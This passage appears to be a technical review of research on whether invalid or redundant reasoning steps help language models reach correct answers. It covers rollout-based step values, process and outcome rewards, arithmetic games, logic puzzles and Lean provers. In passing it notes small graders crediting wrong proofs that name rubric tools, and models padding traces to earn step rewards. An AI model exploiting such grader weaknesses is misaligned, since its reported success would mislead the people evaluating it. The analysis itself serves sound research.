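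Small graders in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) failed in a similar way. They gave credit to wrong proofs that mentioned the right tools, such as Hall's theorem, because the rubric listed those tools. They did better without the rubric. This is a concern for rubric-based rewards like the one Mang and colleagues used, although frontier graders did not have this problem. Strong judges can also come close to human accuracy. GPT-5 matched the experts' verdicts 89.3% of the time on a test set from the Open Proof Corpus.

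Some disagreements over a step are about what validity requires. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a model concluded that a system was "controlled" from two facts without citing the rule that connects them. A formal verifier rejected the step, but the language-model judges accepted it. The step is valid if it may rely on any premise in the problem, but not if it may use only the premises it cites.

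### Four kinds of flaw

A correct answer can follow a flaw for very different reasons, and only some of them suggest that the flaw would help again.

The equilateral assumption is an unjustified special case, and the Open Proof Corpus contains a real example of this error. In a problem about an acute triangle, Grok 3 mini checked the equilateral case and some specific coordinates, attributed the discrepancies to rounding, and concluded that the result held for every acute triangle. Sheng and colleagues' judges found conclusions drawn from specific cases in an average of 59.7% of solutions across 29 models, counting solutions with both right and wrong answers. This shortcut may often work on inequalities because many symmetric ones are tightest when all the variables are equal. Trying that case then gives the right constant without proving it.

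Guessing can also produce right answers. Someone who always chose the most common answer to Sheng and colleagues' relation problems would be right 26% of the time. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looks for guesses in longer traces by estimating the probability of success at points along each trace, using 128 rollouts per prefix. It counts a trace as a likely guess if this probability stays near zero until the very end. On AIME 2024, this pattern appeared in 20% of the correct traces from Qwen2.5-1.5B, 14% of those from Qwen2.5-7B and none from Qwen3-32B. On the easier MATH-500, it appeared in less than 2% for every model. In one trace, Qwen3-0.6B wrote a long, relevant-looking argument and then answered 80, while stating that the argument did not support that answer.

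A lucky guess is technically an invalid step with a large advantage, since it raises the probability of success from near zero to 1. But averaged over all the numbers the model might have guessed, guessing does not change its chance of success. The equilateral assumption is different because it would work again on the next attempt.

Errors can also cancel each other out, as in the boat problem described earlier. Neither Dekoninck and colleagues nor Sheng and colleagues report a separate rate for such cases.

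In other traces, the model corrects the error. Bachmann and colleagues show one in which Llama-3.1-8B overlooks that 17 is odd, which slightly lowers its chance of success, but later fixes the mistake and gets the right answer. Audits of finished proofs probably miss most such errors, because reasoning models can correct them before writing the version that people grade.

### Why an audit cannot show that a flaw helped

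An audit of correct answers measures how many of them contain a flaw. To find out whether the flaw goes together with success, we also need to know how many of all solutions contain it. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{correct}\mid\text{flaw})}{\Pr(\text{correct})} = \frac{\Pr(\text{flaw}\mid\text{correct})}{\Pr(\text{flaw})}.$$

On the inequality problems, 92% of Grok 3 mini's correct answers came from flawed solutions. Flaws are associated with success only if fewer than 92% of all its solutions are flawed. The published figures show only that between 80.5% and 94% failed a step judge, since the logical-gap judge alone rejected 80.5% and 6% passed every test. If the share is 80.5%, flawed solutions were right 81% of the time and sound ones only 31%. If it is 94%, flawed solutions were right 70% of the time and sound ones always.

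Even a clear association would not show that the flaws caused the correct answers. Easy problems may both encourage shortcuts and produce more correct answers. The model may also have recalled the answer, which Nwadike and colleagues note can happen when test questions appear in the training data. In that case, the written steps, valid or not, may have had no effect on the answer.

Looking only at correct traces also makes steps in general seem more helpful than they are. Suppose again that one model writes and completes the steps. A next step $a$ is overrepresented among correct traces by a factor of $Q(s,a)/V(s)$, so among those traces the average success probability after the step is

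$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}\,Q(s,a) = V(s) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\big(Q(s,a)\big)}{V(s)}.$$

In the triangle example, the average success probability among traces that end correctly rises from 0.397 before the opening step to 0.683 after it. Across all traces, the average does not change. Bachmann and colleagues similarly prove that the success probability never falls on average along traces that end correctly. Their proof does not depend on whether the steps are valid.

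### Success probability along a trace

Individual traces are much less regular than this average. Bachmann and colleagues looked for sharp changes in success probability in correct AIME 2024 traces, on problems that the model did not always solve:

| Model | Traces with a sharp rise | Traces with a sharp drop | Monotonic traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40% | 5% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 9.5% | 42% |
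| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 33% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 40% | 17% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 55% | 41% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% | 18% | 36% |

Every continuation had the same total length limit, including the prefix, so longer prefixes did not benefit from extra room to write. The model usually does worse after the steps with sharp drops, even though each of these particular traces recovered. The table excludes traces with wrong answers, so it probably understates how common such drops are.

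One trace plausibly contains both a valid step that hurts and an invalid step that helps. In it, Qwen2.5-7B has to find the radius of a sphere that will hold certain boxes. The model's chance of success rises as it sets up the problem, then falls sharply when it applies the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. Bachmann and colleagues describe this step as "not necessarily wrong", but the bound it gives is too loose to solve the problem. The model ignores the bound in this trace, but other continuations from the same point often fail. The step resembles the coordinate expansion in the triangle example.

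The success probability recovers when the model identifies that the problem is symmetric in two of the sides and uses x = y. Bachmann and colleagues call this a correct insight. But symmetry alone does not guarantee that the best solution has equal sides. For example, the product xy is symmetric, but when x and y are nonnegative and sum to 2, it is smallest when one of them is 0. If the model gave no further reason, it made the same kind of unjustified assumption as in the triangle example, and its chances of success rose. Nobody graded the steps in this trace for validity, so this is only a plausible case of an invalid step that helped.

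Some rises in the success probability have little to do with mathematical content. In another trace, it jumps at the word "corresponding". Bachmann and colleagues suggest that the word makes the model write down the values it has found. Without it, the model tends to carry on with unnecessary calculations and get the values wrong. An invalid step could help in the same way if its wording moves the model on to the next stage.

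Bachmann and colleagues mention that *Thought Anchors*, by Bogdan and colleagues (2025), also samples continuations from partial traces to find which parts help. It focuses on broader types of reasoning, such as backtracking and checking, rather than the mathematical content of particular steps.

### Inserted errors

Resampling from a trace measures steps that the model wrote. Researchers can also insert an error themselves, which lets them control what the error is.

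In several studies that Bachmann and colleagues cite, models were surprisingly robust to such errors. One of these studies, by Boshi Wang and colleagues (2023), concerns invalid reasoning in a prompt's worked examples. Robustness shows that the errors did little damage, but not that they helped. A worked example with bad logic still shows the model how to lay out a solution, and the model can then write valid steps for the new problem. The example's benefit may come entirely from its format.

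Garcia (2026), cited by Taşaltı and colleagues, found that the effect of corrupting a trace depends on where the trace states the answer, not on where it does the calculation. A model may just copy an answer it has already read, so an inserted passage that states the right answer could seem to help even if its reasoning were nonsense.

*RFEval* (2026) avoids this problem. Its instructions for writing flawed mathematical reasoning require the text to stop before the final calculation and not state the answer. The error must also be believable but serious enough to mislead the model, such as treating overlapping events as mutually exclusive. This requirement suits a test of whether models follow bad reasoning, but it selects errors that are likely to do harm, so it is a poor way to find errors that help.

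An inserted error might also help by prompting the model to recheck the whole problem, in which case a plain request to check its work might help as much. When Sheng and colleagues had models criticise and revise their own solutions to 40 inequality problems, the share of Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions with both a correct answer and sound reasoning rose from 43% to 48%. That gain of about two problems is too small to rely on, but it shows how the benefit of rechecking could be mistaken for a benefit of the error.

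### Redundant steps

*Valid ≠ Necessary* (Lee and Yu, 2026) added redundant steps to GSM8K solutions and tested whether reward models would mark them for removal. Some additions duplicated or paraphrased existing steps, some split a step into tiny pieces, and others were circular or irrelevant remarks. The Qwen team's released 7-billion-parameter process reward model kept 97% of the duplicated steps and 97% of the irrelevant ones. Keeping them is correct for a model that judges validity. Lee and Yu did not measure whether the added steps made a model continuing from them less accurate.

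Their main experiment instead shortened traces that Llama-3.1-8B had written. Their method scores steps for repetition, relevance, information density and progress, then deletes some of the low-scoring steps and has a language model merge others into shorter ones. Llama then had to produce the answer again from the shortened trace, without seeing its original answer.

| Change to the GSM8K traces | Tokens removed | Accuracy |
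|---|---|---|
| None | – | 82.0% |
| Selective deletion and merging | 31% | 81.1% |
| Last step deleted | 0.3% | 80.1% |
| 30% of steps deleted at random | 21% | 76.9% |
| 50% of steps deleted at random | 33% | 66.7% |

Lee and Yu removed almost a third of the text from the original traces and lost less than a point of accuracy, so some of that text was clearly unnecessary. But there is no sign that it had lowered accuracy. When they deleted the steps that seemed to make little progress instead of merging them, accuracy fell by 5.4 points, so at least some of those steps were useful.

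After the method removed 44% of the tokens, accuracy rose by 0.9 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Lee and Yu suggest that a cleaner trace may be easier to use. But the gain is only 11 of 1,172 questions, and the method answered 12 fewer questions correctly on GSM8K. The model that merges steps could also have corrected mistakes while rewriting them.

Nie, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNPO*, ran a similar deletion test on long reasoning traces. They found that some attention heads, components that determine which earlier text the model draws on, focus on essential steps while the model writes its final solution. They took correct AIME 2024 traces and deleted either the 30% of steps that one such head attended to most or the 30% it attended to least. Deleting the most attended steps made a correct final solution less likely. Deleting the least attended steps had little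 effect, which is again evidence of wasted length.

They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write fewer of these low-attention steps. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 54.5% to 61.8%, and the traces became about 60% shorter. This gain does not show that the redundant steps had been hurting the model, because the training also rewarded correct answers, and an earlier method with an ordinary length penalty reached 62.2% with somewhat longer traces.

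Nie and colleagues warn that steps that look redundant on a hard problem can still contribute to the solution, so they labelled steps as essential or redundant only on problems that the model solved at least seven times out of eight. A failed approach may show the model what not to try, even if nothing in the final solution depends on that approach.

### When valid content lowers accuracy

Length does cause wrong answers when a model reaches its token limit before finishing. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, Taşaltı and colleagues' two Qwen3.5 models failed to finish 84% to 90% of their attempts at the English AIME 2026 problems, and 10.5% and 16.2% of their attempts were correct. With a limit four times as high, accuracy rose to 75.4% and 84.5%. Under the lower limit, a valid but unnecessary step could reduce the chance of a correct answer by using up tokens. Taşaltı and colleagues did not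 measure how much of the text was unnecessary, so the result shows the effect of long traces in general.

Sheng and colleagues tested more directly whether true statements can hurt. They gave models one or two theorems as hints for 40 of the inequality problems. They chose the theorems that appeared most often in the training set, so the hints were true but not necessarily relevant. These hints lowered the scores of Grok 3 mini, o3-mini and o4-mini but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Theorems known to be relevant raised o3-mini's score by up to 11 points.

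This fits the idea that valid content can help one model complete a solution and hinder another. A weaker model may apply a familiar theorem to a problem where it does not hold, while a stronger one avoids that mistake. However, the hints were in the prompt, not in the model's own reasoning. The scores also required both a right answer and sound steps, so a lower score could mean that the models misused the theorems more often without getting more answers wrong.

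### Comparing steps from the same prefix

A direct test would run many rollouts from the same prefix with an invalid step added, with a valid step added, and with no step added. The success rate with no step added is $V$, so subtracting it from the other two rates would give each step's advantage and show which was the better choice.

An invalid step's measured advantage depends on which valid step it is compared with. In the triangle example, the equilateral assumption's success rate is 20 percentage points higher than the lemma's and 75 points higher than the coordinate expansion's. A fair test would sample many next steps from the model and have people grade their validity before anyone sees the success rates. Using the model's own steps also avoids unfamiliar wording, which might make the model more likely to reject an inserted error.

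To separate the content of an invalid step from its format and length, researchers could add a fourth continuation, a true but uninformative step $f$ in a similar style. For an invalid step $i$,

$$Q(s,i) - V(s) = \underbrace{\big[Q(s,f)-V(s)\big]}_{\text{format and extra tokens}} + \underbrace{\big[Q(s,i)-Q(s,f)\big]}_{\text{content}}.$$

None of the added steps should state the answer. The content term can still include the benefit of rechecking, so researchers would also need to count how often the model explicitly revises the invalid step. If most successful rollouts revise it, the model is succeeding by rejecting the step. Another continuation that only asks the model to check its work would show how much of the benefit rechecking alone could provide.

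The number of rollouts determines how small an effect the test can detect. With $n$ rollouts from each of two continuations, the 95% margin of error for the difference in success rates is at most about $1.39/\sqrt{n}$. For 128 rollouts, that is 12 percentage points, which would be small enough to distinguish the equilateral assumption from the lemma. Detecting a difference of five points could take nearly 800 rollouts per continuation. A general claim about invalid steps would also require many problems, because extra rollouts from one prefix only make the estimate for that prefix more precise.

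None of the studies described here made this comparison. Bachmann and colleagues came closest when they tried to build traces in which every part helps. They sampled several continuations of the same prefix, estimated the success probability after each, and kept the one with the highest. The resulting traces were shorter, and their success probability rose much more steadily. But they split the text into fixed-length chunks rather than steps, and no one graded the chunks for validity. The studies that compared human and rollout labels had graded steps but did not compare alternative steps from the same prefix.

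## Tasks where a program can check validity

When human and rollout labels disagree about a step in informal mathematics, the human annotator may have been wrong. In arithmetic games, logic puzzles and formal proofs, a program can check whether a step is valid, which removes most of the doubt about its validity. In the smallest of these tasks, a program can also determine whether the correct answer can still be reached.

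### Legal moves that lose

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number once, to make 24. Suppose the numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The step 4 / 2 = 2 is correct arithmetic and leaves 1, 2 and 3, but the player can no longer make 24, because the largest number these can produce is (1 + 2) × 3 = 9. The step 1 × 2 = 2 is also correct, and it leaves 2, 3 and 4, whose product is 24.

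In the triangle example, a better completer could still get from the coordinate expansion to the correct answer by doing the algebra carefully. But after 4 / 2 = 2, the success probability is zero for every completer that continues legally without taking the step back.

### Why outcome training estimates success

Yu and colleagues used this game to compare ways of training a guide, a model that scores partial solutions during a search. One of their guides learned only from final results. As described earlier, its best score for a prefix is the fraction of training solutions through that prefix that end correctly. To see why, suppose that $n$ training solutions pass through a prefix and $k$ of them succeed. If the model can give each prefix its own score $v$, this prefix adds

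$$k(1-v)^2 + (n-k)\,v^2$$

to the total squared error. The derivative is $2(nv-k)$, which is zero at $v = k/n$, and the curve opens upwards, so this is the minimum. As $n$ grows, $k/n$ approaches the success probability for the model that wrote the solutions, working without a guide.

The training data had 100 solutions per problem. The Game of 24 has few possible first moves, so many of the solutions share a prefix and $k/n$ can be a reasonable estimate. Two solutions to a word problem rarely share more than their first few words, so most prefixes have a single result of 0 or 1. The guide then has to generalise from similar prefixes, and the proof doesn't establish how well it will do that.

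### Three guides compared

Yu and colleagues trained three guides on the same solutions, written by a Llama2 model with 7 billion parameters:

- The validity guide learned whether each step's arithmetic was correct and used only available numbers.
- The helpfulness guide learned whether each step lay on a winning path, according to a complete list of solutions.
- The outcome guide learned whether the final expression made 24.

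The first two sets of labels agreed on only 56.9% of steps. Every step on a winning path is legal, so the disagreement runs in one direction, and the other 43.1% of steps were legal but not on any winning path. (This includes later moves in games that were already lost.)

At each stage of the search, the model wrote 20 candidate steps and the guide chose which partial solutions to keep. The table shows the share of games won:

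| Partial solutions kept | Validity guide | Helpfulness guide | Outcome guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20, choosing only at the end | 60.3% | 61.7% | 65.3% |
| 10 | 53.3% | 68.7% | 72.3% |
| 5 | 27.7% | 73.3% | 78.0% |
| 2 | 9.7% | 78.7% | 76.0% |
| 1 | 6.0% | 72.7% | 76.7% |

The validity guide was useful for choosing among finished games, since a legal game that ends in 24 is a win, but it hurt performance when used to score unfinished ones. When the search kept only one partial solution, it won less often than the model did with no guide, taking the most likely token each time (11%). The guide's labels did not favor 1 × 2 over 4 / 2, and a search that keeps only one position can't go back. Even with 100 candidates per stage, the success rate was 4.7% when the search kept one partial solution, compared with 93.3% when the guide was used only to choose among finished games.

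The outcome guide did about as well as the helpfulness guide, although the helpfulness guide learned faster.

On GSM8K, the choice of guide mattered much less. With 100 candidates per stage, the best accuracy was 72.2% for the validity guide, 74.9% for the helpfulness guide and 73.8% for the outcome guide. The validity and helpfulness labels agreed on 98.6% of steps, so Yu and colleagues conclude that correct steps in GSM8K typically lead to correct answers.

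The GSM8K labels don't quite support that. GPT-4 supplied them, and a valid step counted as unhelpful only if GPT-4 called it unnecessary. Nobody tested whether the model could finish from such a step, and only a third of the model's unguided solutions were right. GPT-4 also agreed with human annotators only 86% to 87% of the time, so the GSM8K results are less convincing than the other half of the comparison, which has exact labels. The outcome guide did have one clear advantage on GSM8K, since it needed 7,473 known answers instead of 2.6 million step labels.

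### Deductions that add nothing

A valid deduction in a logic puzzle never rules out a correct solution, because it follows from the clues, but it can still be useless. In *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models with a reward intended to distinguish useful deductions from useless ones. The model writes each step in words and as a formula. The formula is checked by Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once.

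Let $D$ be the general rules of the puzzle, such as one person per house, $C$ the clues, and $P$ the earlier steps that caused no contradiction. A formula $z$ is:

- *valid* if $D$, $C$ and $z$ can all hold together, but $D$, $C$ and not-$z$ cannot;
- *tautological* if $D$ and not-$z$ cannot hold together, so that $z$ follows from the rules alone;
- *novel* if it is valid, isn't tautological, doesn't merely restate a clue, and $D$, $P$ and not-$z$ can still hold together.

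Suppose the clues say that Bob drinks tea and that the tea drinker lives in House 2. The step "Bob lives in House 2" is valid and novel. Repeating it is valid but not novel, and "Bob does not live in two houses" is tautological. The last test for novelty leaves out the clues because every valid step follows from them, so no valid step would count as new if they were included.

Rewarding steps for validity would also reward every repetition of a valid step. The number of novel steps is limited, however, because each one must exclude at least one arrangement that the earlier steps allowed. Three houses with three people, three pets and three drinks have $6^3 = 216$ arrangements, so a trace can contain at most 215 novel steps.

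A model can still pad its reasoning, because a novel step is not necessarily an important one. It could note that Alice isn't in House 2, then that she isn't in House 3, and both steps would be novel. "Alice is in House 1" would not be, since it follows from the other two.

The full reward gives most weight to the correct answer, adds credit for novel steps and for agreement between the steps and the answer, and subtracts for contradictions. The table compares it with the better of two rewards based on outcomes, on logic-grid puzzles (ZebraLogic) and law-school admission questions (AR-LSAT):

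| Model | ZebraLogic: outcome | No novelty | Full | AR-LSAT: outcome | No novelty | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.6 | 19.3 | 54.0 | 35.7 | 42.6 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 67.3 | 61.4 | 73.7 | 66.5 | 67.4 | 72.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 49.0 | 53.7 | 55.7 | 29.1 | 27.4 | 34.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.9 | 69.4 | 77.9 | 67.3 | 56.5 | 73.9 |

The full reward performed best every time. Without the novelty term, the remaining step rewards did worse than rewarding outcomes alone in five of the eight comparisons.

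Traces from Qwen3-4B-Thinking suggest why validity is not enough. In the ZebraLogic puzzles the model solved, 98% of the steps that Z3 could read were valid without the novelty term and 99% with it, so a validity score would barely distinguish the two sets of traces. But the traces averaged 35 steps without the term and 22 with it.

However, Ali and colleagues did not test a reward for every valid step. Their reward without novelty covers only consistency and the absence of contradictions, so the case against rewarding validity alone rests mainly on the argument about repetition. Z3 also checks steps against the model's translation of the clues, so a correct deduction from a mistranslated clue counts as valid. This could explain why 99% of the readable steps were valid even in the puzzles that the fully trained model got wrong.

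### Accepted moves in a proof assistant

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. A proof begins with a goal, which is the statement to be proved. Each command, called a *tactic*, closes a goal or replaces it with others. Suppose the goal is "P or Q" and only Q is provable. The tactic *left* replaces the goal with P. Lean accepts this because a proof of P would prove "P or Q", but the new goal has no proof.

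Deriving a true lemma, by contrast, adds a fact and leaves the goal unchanged, so any proof that worked before still works. It can lower the chance of success only by using up effort or leading the prover to try a worse route. The coordinate expansion and the deductions in a logic puzzle are moves of this kind, whereas *left* resembles 4 / 2 = 2.

A choice that makes a proof impossible to complete can look like progress. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes proving 2 ≤ 5 by finding a number $m$ with 2 ≤ $m$ and $m$ ≤ 5. A prover that chooses $m = 7$ can prove the first goal, 2 ≤ 7, immediately, but the second goal becomes 7 ≤ 5, which is false.

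Rewarding accepted tactics would reward all of these moves. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, limit the problem by tying step rewards to the outcome. Every tactic in a finished proof earns 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error earn −0.05, and the rest earn −0.1. The choice of *left* and a true lemma earn the same small penalty if the proof fails, and a pointless tactic earns 1 if the proof succeeds. Validity changes a tactic's reward by only 0.05, compared with at least 1.05 for finishing the proof.

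They added these step rewards to an ordinary outcome reward. The table shows the share of problems that one of their models solved within 64 attempts:

| Training | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| Outcome reward | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| Step rewards | 56.8% | 17.9% |
| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% |
| Both, with equal penalties for accepted and failing tactics | 58.7% | 18.1% |

The last two rows isolate the effect of validity, which adds less than a point on each benchmark. With 32 attempts, equal penalties gave a score 0.6 points higher on MiniF2F and 1.0 lower on ProofNet. Information about which tactics Lean had accepted therefore made little difference once the reward included the outcome.

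### Estimating what remains to be proved

Provers that search step by step need some way to tell promising goals from hopeless ones. AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, estimates how many more tactics a goal needs, counted along the longest branch of the proof. Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so the goal's value is the negative of that number.

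A valid tactic that achieves nothing may leave the probability of success unchanged, so its advantage by that measure is zero. Measuring by distance penalises the same tactic with an advantage of −1, because it uses a step without reducing the number of tactics still needed.

Dead ends are harder to estimate this way. An unprovable goal is infinitely far from a proof, but AlphaProof's network learns only from completed proofs and disproofs, which contain no such goals, so it learns how long a proof is likely to be if one exists. After the tactic *left*, only the search's failed attempts to prove P would indicate that it is a dead end.

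NanoProof, released in October 2026, uses the same design with a much smaller model. It proves 50.8% of MiniF2F within 16 attempts, far below AlphaProof's best result of 99.6%, but Kripner and Straka report in more detail what happens to valid tactics that don't help. The search drops any tactic that leads back to a goal already on the current path, and in a typical run this removed 18% of the otherwise valid tactics.

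Once NanoProof has a proof, it tries deleting tactics one at a time and checks whether the rest still works. This shortened 59% of the proofs with more than one tactic, in one case from 30 tactics to three. Only the shortened proof becomes training data, so the model doesn't learn to imitate unnecessary tactics or to overestimate how far it is from a finished proof. The deleted tactics all came from successful proofs, so they were unnecessary but hadn't prevented NanoProof from finishing the proof.

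*VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to estimate the probability that a partial proof can be completed in a few steps, and drops those the model rates as infeasible. Lean's acceptance of the steps would be a poor substitute for this estimate. With five sampled proofs per theorem, Claude Haiku 5.5 had failed to solve 69 theorems and GPT-6 Luna 95. Of these, 41 and 56 respectively had an attempt in which Lean accepted every step but goals remained unproved.

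The same critic also estimates whether the search will solve a theorem at all. Adding the results for the two models gives:

| Estimated chance | Theorems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 52 | 6% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 25 | 48% |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 28 | 82% |
| 0.6 or more | 31 | 81% |

The estimates separate theorems with almost no chance of being solved from the rest quite well, but they are too low for theorems in the middle of the range. Theorems in the first row also received a smaller search budget, which could have caused the predicted failures. The smaller budget probably explains little of the gap, because rival methods with full budgets solved at most two of these theorems per model.

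Better forecasts did not lead to more proofs here. Without the critic, the search solved one more theorem with Claude but cost 41% more, and solved five more with GPT-6 Luna but cost 26% more. This search can return to an earlier state, so a bad choice such as *left* wastes effort but does not necessarily prevent a proof. The Game of 24 search that kept a single position could not undo the same kind of mistake.

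### Where an invalid step can still help

A proof that passes Lean's final check contains no invalid step, so an invalid prefix never leads to success. This is the first of the two conditions under which rollouts recover validity. The second, that every valid prefix has some chance of success, fails with the tactic *left*. Formal proofs are therefore useful for testing valid steps that do harm, but not for measuring how often invalid steps help. For example, Lean would reject the equilateral assumption unless the prover also supplied the affine argument that justifies it.

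The Game of 24 is less strict, because only the final expression has to be right. Yu and colleagues found solutions with wrong intermediate steps and correct final answers. They suggest these solutions explain why the outcome-trained model was better at choosing among 100 finished games, winning 95.3% against 93.3% for each of the other two. They don't report how common such solutions were or whether the wrong steps helped.

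A formal check can accept a false proof if the software that performs it is faulty. During development, the NanoProof prover produced 12 false proofs that the interface to Lean accepted because it did not pass every step to Lean's core checker. Running the proofs directly in Lean exposed the errors. Kripner and Straka changed the interface and now check every finished proof separately.

Unjustified steps can also help before the formal proof begins. Four of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems that Hubert and colleagues attempted required finding an answer as well as proving it. Another model, Gemini, guessed hundreds of candidate answers. AlphaProof disproved most of the wrong ones and proved the right answer for three of the four problems. Such a guess would be an invalid step in a written solution, but here it gave AlphaProof the correct statement to prove, and the finished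 proof did not depend on how Gemini had found the answer.
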